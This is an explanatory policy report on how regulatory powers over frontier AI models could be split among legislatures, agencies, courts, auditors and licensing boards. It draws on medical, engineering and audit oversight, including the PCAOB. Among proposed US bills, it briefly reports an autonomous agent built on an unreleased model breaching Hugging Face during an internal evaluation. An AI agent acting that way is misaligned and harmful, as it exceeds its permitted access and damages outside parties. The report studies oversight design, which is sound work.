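# Dividing regulatory authority over frontier AI among several bodies

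## What has to be decided about a frontier model, and who could decide it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, known as developers, train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Laws need a threshold that officials can check, so they mostly use proxies, which are the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, or results on capability tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, would start at 10²⁶ operations and add duties for developers with higher revenue and spending, according to the *Section-by-Section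 Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

Thresholds for which models count go out of date. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. They also warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. So even deciding which models count requires somebody with the power to change the threshold.

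Regulating these models also requires the powers to decide what risk is acceptable, write technical rules, permit training or release, check developers' claims, supervise those who check them, and stop a dangerous model. One agency can hold all these powers, or a legislature can divide them among several public and private bodies. Medicine, company accounting and aviation have worked with divided powers for decades. For frontier AI, most of the division is recent or still proposed.

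### One model, from plan to update

Before a developer trains a model larger than any of its earlier ones, somebody has to decide how much risk from it is tolerable. Risk managers call this limit a risk acceptance criterion. In older industries it usually combines likelihood with severity, such as a requirement that the yearly chance of the product contributing to a mass-casualty accident stay below a stated figure. Technical knowledge helps to estimate that chance, but it cannot determine how large a chance the public should bear, or in exchange for what.

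Frontier developers rarely state such a criterion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes two substitutes. The more common is the capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers particular safeguards and serves as a proxy for likelihood and harm. Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds over some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Two companies could therefore assess nearly identical models and reach opposite conclusions without either making an error.

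At present the developer mostly makes this choice. Companies that sign the EU code write their own acceptance criteria, justify them to the Commission's AI Office, and then decide whether to proceed with development, release and use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework zero for how it set its tolerance, because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should not set tolerances alone, and cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. "Third parties" could mean a parliament or a private institute.

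Someone then has to turn the criterion into a technical rule that an engineer can test. A typical rule would name an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or how it behaves), a score, and the safeguards required at that score. A legislature can leave this step largely undone. The FRONTIER Act would define acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, without specifying a test or a number. Private assessors would apply that definition, so unless later rules narrowed it, they, rather than Congress, would decide much of what counts as acceptable risk.

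One decision is whether a developer may start training a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) outlines rules that tighten in stages. The developer at first only notifies the government, later submits a risk assessment, and eventually waits for a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already require. Belfield would use compute as the trigger for these requirements because people often learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may already be possible to steal it. This argument depends on compute remaining the main driver of progress, and Belfield concedes that large algorithmic gains or advances in distributed training would weaken it. A legislature can also make the decision itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, one of the bills described in *Priorities And Prospects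 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

Once a model works, the developer's staff start using it, often before any customer does, so rules that begin at release miss this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to third parties, so it probably would not have applied to the breach that prompted it.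 The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does extend to internal use.

Public release raises the question of permission again, and the form of release matters. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) separates a gate for access through an API, where customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers, from a gate for publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can withdraw API access but cannot recall published weights. A power to stop the model is therefore of little use once the weights are published, and any approval has to come before then.

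Release is also when outsiders most need to know whether the developer's claims are true. The developer may claim that the model refuses to help with biological weapons, or that nobody can easily steal the weights. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim like these. An audit is broader, with a qualified party systematically examining a company's records, technology and practices against a stated standard. Because auditors need confidential information, the public cannot easily judge their work, so someone else has to judge whether they are fit to do it. The usual method is accreditation, formal recognition that a tester or auditor is competent and independent enough for the task.

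The developer then changes the model by fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools and altering its safeguards. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. A law needs a comparable rule for deciding when an updated model counts as a new one. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text that Trahan's office published, would add the computing used for later fine-tuning to the original total and leave an official in the Commerce Department to define a "substantial" modification. Whoever writes that definition decides how often the developer has to repeat the earlier steps.

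At any of these points somebody may need to order a stop, and the developer may want to contest it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which the developer could challenge in a quick hearing and then in federal court. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model may then keep running until the judge rules, whereas under an agency order it would be off while the parties argue.

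### The bodies that could hold these powers

Eight kinds of body recur across regulated industries. Individual cases vary, but each kind has typical strengths and gaps.

| Body | Expertise | Legal force | Money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Little technical knowledge of its own | Can create or remove all the other powers | Taxes | Open to lobbying and electoral pressure |
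| Government agency | Depends on pay and hiring rules | Binding rules, permits and penalties, within its statute | Public budget or industry fees | Political leaders can steer it; staff may move to industry |
| Court | Law, seldom engineering | Strong, but only after someone brings a case | Public budget | High |
| Standards body, which writes technical rules or test methods | High, often from company employees | None until a law or contract adopts the standard | Membership fees and sales | Limited where companies supply the experts |
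| Accreditor | Judging testers and auditors | Usually depends on a statute or on buyers' demands | Fees from those it accredits | Moderate |
| Private auditor | High if it can hire well and gets access | Mostly contractual | Fees, often from the company under audit | Weak if the client chooses and pays |
| Professional body | The members' own | Strong where the law reserves work for licensed members | Members' fees | Independent of the state more than of the profession |
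| Expert committee or institute | High on narrow questions | Usually advisory | Public or charitable grants | Depends on who appoints the members |

Expertise and legal authority often belong to different bodies. The EU's AI Office has a law to enforce, but the chairs of the safety chapter of the Commission's code thought it had too few specialists. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, they urged it to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit the way Britain's AI Security Institute does, with in-house headhunters, fast hiring and pay that is unusually high for government. The British institute has the specialists but no regulation to enforce.

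Legislatures have a different weakness, which is that they are slow. Obernolte and Trahan's first AI draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They split it into 11 bills. Over the summer, the Science Committee approved those assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. At this pace, a legislature can set a general level of acceptable risk, but it would struggle to keep a test method current.

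### Four ways of splitting the work

A split by function gives different bodies different jobs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a fairly pure example, the developer writes its safety framework, a private assessor judges it, the Commerce Secretary can order the model stopped, and a court reviews that order.

Different bodies could also hold authority at different stages of a model's development. One might approve training, another inspect data centres during the run, and a third authorise release. Belfield's scheme partly follows this pattern, since outside risk assessors could review the plan and government safety institutes could test the resulting model.

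Federations and the EU commonly divide authority by territory, between a central body and regional or national ones, which leads to disputes over whose rule prevails. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar US states from adding obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan was reworking the bill to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one.

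In a split by level, one body regulates and another supervises it. The mildest form is delegation, in which a regulator hands over part of its checking or approving but keeps legal responsibility. In the EU, for example, notified bodies designated by member states assess and certify many products before sale. A self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by an industry, has a larger role. It writes and enforces the industry's rules, normally under an agency that can approve, amend or override what it does. The FRONTIER Act would also split authority by level, with a Commerce official licensing and overseeing private assessors of AI developers, called independent verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards.

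Most real arrangements combine two or more of these, and the combination matters. A body with a narrow job and a strong supervisor is in a very different position from one with the same job and no supervisor.

### What a licence attaches to

A licence is official permission that a person, firm or product needs in order to operate. A doctor's licence applies to a person, a bank's charter to a firm, and a new medicine's approval to a product. The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI, and several since, conflate these three kinds of licence, which serve different purposes.

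Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require separate approvals for companies and for high-risk systems. She released it as a framework in October 2026 and had not introduced it as a bill by late November. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, which would make them personally liable but would not require them to qualify for a licence before taking the job.

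A firm's licence remains valid through every model update but provides little information about any particular model. Withdrawing it is drastic, because that stops everything the company does. Product approval is more precise, but it goes out of date each time the product changes, which for a frontier model may be every few weeks. Approval can also be required at several points. The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes between licensing the hardware, the creation of a model and its dissemination, and concludes that a full US regime of this kind would almost certainly need new legislation.

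### Why divide the powers, and what it costs

The simplest reason to divide authority is that no single body in the table has everything the work requires. An elected legislature has the better claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, while a testing laboratory is better placed to measure that danger. Dividing authority also takes the checking away from people with a stake in the result, such as developers, who are under pressure to release their own models. It may also slow regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the interests of those it regulates, because a company would have to win over several bodies instead of one. This protection is weak if the bodies all recruit from the same few companies or depend on those companies' fees.

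But wherever authority is divided, both bodies can miss a problem or do the same work twice. Handovers also take time. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who would still have to make a determination before ordering anything. Blame becomes easier to shift, since the auditor can blame the standard and the agency can blame the auditor. The biggest problem for frontier AI may be staffing, because few people can evaluate these models well, developers compete for them, and each new body needs some. A single agency also has internal boundaries and delays, so a divided system has to be compared with a real agency, not an ideal one.

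The same five questions can be put to a medical board, an aviation regulator or an AI law:

1. Who sets acceptable risk? Where the law is silent or very general, the answer is whoever applies it, often the company itself.
2. Who writes the technical rule that turns this level of risk into something testable?
3. Who checks that the person, firm or product meets the rule, and with what access?
4. Who checks the checker, and can that body remove a bad one?
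5. Who can stop the activity, how quickly, and who hears the appeal?

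## Doctors and engineers: separate bodies to teach, examine, license and discipline

In the United States, separate organisations approve medical schools, set the licensing examination for doctors, approve hospital training and issue licences. No federal agency runs the whole process. Most of these organisations are private, and they matter because state licensing laws require the credentials they control.

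### From medical school to a licence

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits the schools that grant the MD degree. Their students take the three tests of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), usually two during medical school and the third during residency. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes, which provide paid, supervised hospital training. State medical boards generally require one to three years of residency before they grant a full licence. Graduates of osteopathic and foreign schools follow parallel routes.

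| Body | What it can refuse | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| LCME | A school's accreditation, which its students need to sit the USMLE | The US Department of Education recognises it as an accreditor; two medical associations sponsor it |
| USMLE, which two non-profits own | A passing score | No government agency directly; state boards choose to rely on it |
| ACGME | A residency programme's accreditation | Its own board; Medicare's payments for training give its decisions financial weight |
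| State medical board | The licence, at entry or later | The legislature sets its powers and courts hear appeals |
| Specialty board | Certification as a specialist | A private umbrella body, the American Board of Medical Specialties |

The state licence covers the whole of medicine, so a psychiatrist may legally operate on a knee. Hospitals and insurers prevent this, mostly by asking for specialty certification, which the law does not require. None of these bodies sets a numerical limit on how often a doctor may harm patients. Boards and courts compare a doctor's conduct with what competent colleagues would have done, so the profession defines much of the acceptable risk.

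The board that issues a doctor's licence also disciplines the doctor. It investigates complaints, takes some to a formal hearing, and can impose anything from a censure or compulsory training to revocation. Discipline is the weakest part of the system. Sharma (2025), who proposes similar boards for AI engineers in the law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, concedes that the medical boards are understaffed, poorly funded and unable to monitor how doctors practise. Unlike the examination, which automatically stops candidates who fail, discipline therefore depends on somebody complaining, and a bad doctor may keep a licence for years.

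### Engineers, and the exemption for industry

Engineering has a similar arrangement with fewer bodies. ABET, a private non-profit, accredits degree programmes. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, writes two examinations. Candidates usually take the first around graduation and the second, the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) examination, after about four years of experience. The state board then issues the licence and handles discipline. A licensed engineer puts a personal seal on plans, and public authorities refuse plans that lack one.

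Most American engineers never get a licence. State laws commonly contain an industrial exemption, which lets a company's employees design its own products without one. A carmaker's staff can therefore design brakes unlicensed, although a licensed engineer has to seal the drawings for a bridge. The usual justification is that the company is responsible for the product under liability law and any applicable product regulation. An AI developer's engineers are in much the same position as the carmaker's, because they work on their employer's own models.

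Few people need a software engineering licence, and the examination created for it did not last. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but for years candidates had to sit an examination in another discipline. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes how the society, the Texas board and two bodies from IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, began promoting software licensing in 2007 and developed a dedicated examination. NCEES first offered it in 2013 and counted 81 candidates in total after five sittings. It withdrew the examination after April 2019.

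The software engineering examination had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any examination that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and this one was far below that. Tim Miller, NCEES's director of examination services, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an examination when the boards do not regulate the profession. Few software graduates were taking even the first of the two examinations. Hardly anyone had a practical reason to take the software examination, so the low numbers don't show that its questions were bad or that software was too young a field to examine.

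### Whether licensing protects the public

The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses US death records from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states required midwives to hold a licence. Most women then gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so the study could link a rule about midwives to the deaths it was meant to prevent. It compares the change in maternal deaths in states that adopted a licensing law with the change in other states, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

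Licensing cut maternal deaths by about 7 to 8 per cent. Midwives attended perhaps 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so the fall among their own patients may have been nearer 18 per cent, though this rests on the strong assumption that licensing did not change their share of births. There was no comparable fall in deaths from tetanus or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, which suggests that general progress in hygiene does not explain the result.

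Some states required midwives to have only basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and even there deaths fell by about 5 per cent. States that required an examination did no measurably better. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have helped more, but the estimate was too imprecise to say. The effect was clearest in towns, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly.

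Dentistry provides the standard evidence on the other side. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, Kleiner and Kudrle examined the teeth of young Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. They classed a state as strict if fewer than 80 per cent of candidates passed its dental examination and it did not readily accept dentists licensed elsewhere. Recruits from strict states had no healthier teeth. Moving from the loosest regime to the strictest raised dental prices by 14 to 16 per cent, and dentists in strict states earned 10 per cent more, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997).

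These findings are compatible. Kleiner and Kudrle measured the effect of stricter licensing requirements in states that already licensed dentists, while Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of introducing requirements where midwifery had been almost wholly unregulated. Together, the studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from enforcing a modest minimum standard, and that further strictness mostly raises prices. But two studies of different occupations and periods can't establish a general rule.

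Other research is less clear. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a review of 19 licensing studies, conducted by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Three studies found better outcomes for consumers, four found worse ones, and the rest were unclear, mixed or neutral. Using data from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began licensing midwives who are not nurses, with little sign of an effect on the health of mothers or infants. Licensing widened the choice of provider in that case, but it would narrow the choice where it adds a new barrier.

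### Boards run by the people they license

Legislatures often give practitioners most of the seats on a licensing board because practitioners know the work best. But practitioners also gain when the board keeps competitors out. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a board of eight members. Six had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists, and one was a hygienist. The governor appointed only the remaining member, a consumer, and the statute gave public officials no way to remove elected members.

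Dentists in the state earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. Around 2003, people who were not dentists began offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and neither its hygienist nor its consumer member took part. From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, often with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to whitening kiosks, and the newcomers left the market.

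North Carolina's dental law did not mention teeth whitening. The board sent letters instead of proposing a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed. The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with unfair competition. The board argued that it was protected by a doctrine that shields states from federal antitrust law when they choose to restrict competition.

The U.S. Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity by six votes to three. States may still let active members of an occupation control the board that regulates it, but such a board has immunity only if the state actively supervises what it does. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, must actually review their substance rather than merely have the authority to do so, and must not compete in the same market.

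The history of midwifery gives another reason for outside supervision. As Anderson and colleagues recount, doctors in the early 1900s blamed midwives for childbed fever and campaigned to license or abolish them. Studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infection from other patients. The state was taking advice from the most respected practitioners, who had misjudged the source of the danger.

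### How state licensing coped with telemedicine

State licensing works most easily when doctor and patient are in the same state. States generally treat care as taking place where the patient is, so a doctor in Ohio who sees a patient in Michigan by video usually needs a Michigan licence. In 1996 the Federation of State Medical Boards proposed a limited licence for treating patients across state lines, but only a minority of states adopted it. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact began issuing licences in 2017, and more than 40 states have since joined.

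The compact speeds up licensing without creating a national licence. One state, usually the one where the doctor lives or mainly works, checks the doctor's record, and other members then issue their own licences based on that check. The doctor pays each state and answers to each board. Applicants need a clean disciplinary record and specialty certification, which is otherwise voluntary. If the main state revokes a licence, the doctor loses the others automatically.

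Getting from the first proposal to a working scheme took about two decades. In the spring of 2020, by contrast, nearly every state relaxed its rules within weeks by emergency order, although many of those waivers later expired. Fifty separate boards were slow to agree on a permanent change, but each could move quickly alone when a governor told it to. Telemedicine was also a fairly easy test of the system, because it changed where doctors could work but left most of what they need to know the same.

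### Proposals to license people who build or test AI

Sharma wants to make AI engineering a licensed profession. Anyone building AI products for sale would need standardised training, proof of competence and a licence from a federal board, which could revoke it. The board would include members of the public, and Sharma suggests giving it equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers. The profession would write detailed technical and ethical standards, and engineers who fell below them could face discipline and malpractice suits. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, might handle enforcement.

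The argument for licensing engineers is that they can see bad decisions being made, but their employers reward them for staying quiet. An engineer who could lose their licence would have a reason to refuse and a professional standard to cite. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is new and has no consensus on good practice. Sharma replies that licensing is how a field reaches that consensus. Medicine gives this some support, since doctors still prescribe drugs whose workings they do not fully understand. But if licensing begins before engineers agree on good practice, examiners will have little to test.

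The proposal's exemptions are a problem for frontier AI. Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source work, reasoning that a doctor doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. Training a model would count as engineering, but the board would decide where engineering ends and research begins. The exemptions could therefore cover internal work, such as the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, and the publication of a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

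*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests a narrower form of licensing as part of a plan for an industry-funded regulator under a federal agency. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and the regulator could require a licence for those who sign off on required evaluations. The licence would make these officers personally accountable, and an officer who fell out with one developer could take it to another. This is closer to the engineer's seal than to the doctor's licence, because it covers sign-off on particular documents and leaves most of the staff unlicensed.

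In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want evaluation to become a profession. They propose stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer. They do not ask for evaluators to be licensed. They are concerned about the supply of independent evaluators, which a demanding licence could shrink.

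### What a personal licence would add

A surgeon operates on a known patient, and a civil engineer seals a known set of drawings. A frontier model is built by many people, and a dangerous ability may come from the combination of data, training and tools even if none of those people made an obvious mistake. Sharma answers that malpractice law already apportions blame within hospitals and law firms, and that a duty to document decisions would help to trace errors. This approach works best where someone skipped a known precaution, and much less well where nobody knew which precaution was needed.

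The company also keeps the power to decide how much computing to buy, how long to test and when to release. If a licensed engineer refuses to continue, the company can replace them with another or move them to a different project. Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would make executives personally liable. Compared with that, a licence adds proof of competence, duties to someone other than the employer, and a penalty that still applies in the person's next job.

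Those additions would matter most where the law reserves a specific act for licence holders. The software examination failed to attract candidates partly because software engineers could do almost everything without it. If a developer could not release a model until a licensed evaluator had signed the test report, people would have a reason to qualify, and an evaluator could hold up a release by refusing to sign. The developer could still look for a more agreeable evaluator. To limit that, the law could require the developer to disclose every refusal to the regulator, and protect the person who refused from dismissal. None of this would replace a power to stop the company, because a professional board can only punish the person who signed.

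The dental findings suggest that a hard entry test could leave public institutes and independent auditors with even fewer qualified evaluators to hire, at higher pay. The midwifery findings support starting with a short list of basic requirements and enforcing them.

### Who would write the examination

NCEES sets examinations carefully but slowly. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards had to write in support before NCEES approved the examination, which it then expected to take two and a half to three years to produce. For its civil engineering examinations, NCEES surveys practitioners about what a competent engineer has to know and generally revises the specifications every five to seven years, according to ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations*. On a five-year cycle, an AI examination specified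 in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would not be due for revision until 2026.

Putting the standards into a statute would be worse. Sharma describes how American legislatures wrote medical practice guidelines into law, where they went out of date but still protected doctors from lawsuits. Professional manuals are easier to revise but can be slow to produce. Psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which Sharma presents as a model, took thousands of experts six years of reviews and field tests.

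For frontier AI, the content of an examination is as difficult as its timetable. Nguyen and colleagues say that frontier assessment has no settled science, that models outgrow the benchmarks, and that results often come without a stated uncertainty. An examination on current methods would mostly test whether candidates had read the latest papers. It could instead cover more durable subjects, such as statistics, experimental design, the secure handling of dangerous models, and when to report a concern over an employer's head. Supervised work could then teach current techniques, as residency does in medicine, and short periodic reassessments could replace a single test at the start of a career.

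Somebody would still have to choose the exam questions and supervise the trainees, and many of the people best able to do so work for the developers. A state board under their control would be subject to the dental ruling. The immunity doctrine in that ruling concerns states, so a federal board would face different law, but its members would have the same conflict of interest. Filling half the seats with outsiders would help only if they could tell which proposed requirements protected the public and which mainly suited the companies whose staff had drafted them.

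## Company auditors: a public board that inspects private checkers

An American company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts every year and pay a private accounting firm to audit them. Investors rely on the auditor because they cannot see the company's books. People outside a frontier developer are in a similar position, so proposals for outside checks on AI often borrow from financial auditing.

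### Who does what

State boards license accountants. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, writes the accounting rules, such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. Private firms audit companies' accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002, oversees those firms. It registers them, sets auditing standards, inspects their work and disciplines them, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

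The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, supervises both FASB and the PCAOB. It has the authority to write accounting rules itself but accepts FASB's. It appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and standards.

An auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to an investor. Nobody in this system sets a tolerable number of false accounts. The auditor judges how large such an error must be for each client, and so makes part of the decision about acceptable risk, although a regulator or court may later disagree with that judgment.

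### Peer review and the fall of Arthur Andersen

Before 2002 the auditing profession mostly policed itself. Under a programme begun in 1977, firms that audited public companies had another accounting firm review their quality controls every three years. Reviewers had a reason to be lenient because other firms would soon review them. A Public Oversight Board oversaw the programme, but it could not impose fines and depended on the profession for funding. In 2000 the profession's institute temporarily refused to fund special reviews of whether firms were following the rules on financial independence from their clients.

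Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, a Houston energy trader. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron had used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. It corrected several years of results in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December. A month later Andersen announced that Deloitte & Touche, a competitor, had completed a peer review of Andersen and found its quality controls adequate.

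Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It then gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted hiding billions of dollars in costs. For audits of public companies, the act replaced peer review with inspections by the PCAOB's own staff. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants, and a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work, so it does not depend on the audit firms' goodwill. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. It moved the hiring of the auditor from a company's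 managers to a committee of its directors, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

### Whether inspection improved audits

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and a few at random, and they concentrate on difficult areas such as revenue. People usually quote the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct.

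Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

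The record is worse over a longer period. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Audits of brokerage firms are worse still. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found fault with 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025.

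These rates cannot show whether inspection works, because they rise when audits get worse but also when inspectors get stricter or pick harder cases. In March 2025 the PCAOB credited its own "focused efforts" for the improvement in 2024. EY attributes its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The earlier trend implied a rate of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, but the rate fell to 8 per cent, and the PCAOB published no study explaining why. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. An audit firm has 30 days to contest a draft report before the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The delays would fit a successful challenge by one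 or more firms. The post calls this speculation, and outsiders cannot check it because the law keeps the drafts secret.

Better evidence comes from foreign audit firms. Some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect local firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with similar companies whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, and some of the additional warnings may have been wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that auditors report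 more bad news when someone may check their work.

### Cost, box-ticking and concentration

The PCAOB's fee for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins says the fee works as a tax. Companies also pay for the extra hours auditors spend preparing for inspection, which probably cost more than the fee. Lamoreaux's results suggest that investors benefit in return, but they do not measure the benefit in dollars.

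Another complaint is that auditors learn to satisfy the inspector. Brundage and colleagues describe a focus on procedure that, even after the 2002 reforms, can miss wider problems. Former PCAOB employees at KPMG also obtained confidential lists of audits due for inspection, and the firm's staff improved the paperwork beforehand. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. The case is a reason to keep inspections unpredictable, though it also shows that the results mattered to KPMG.

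Even the aim of inspection is somewhat vague. In 2026 George Botic, a board member and former acting chair, was still asking whether the PCAOB should formally define audit quality, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's advocacy group, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings measure compliance with standards and are not a full assessment of a firm.

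Market concentration is a harder problem to solve. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value. If a regulator closed one of the four, large companies would have three to choose from, or fewer where conflicts of interest ruled some out, so the regulator can hardly use its most severe penalty. Inspection may also have increased concentration by driving small firms out. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But those that left had poorer records than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to issue warnings. Sending more work to the next-largest firms is not an obvious remedy, given BDO's and Grant Thornton's deficiency rates.

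### The PCAOB at the end of 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the provision, so the board survived, but the SEC could reshape it without new legislation. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, the SEC has been able to dismiss the board's members at will.

The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY. The board's 2026 budget is down 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the chairman's pay is down 52 per cent. Canadian Accountant reports a staff reduction of about five per cent. Enforcement actions fell in 2025, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

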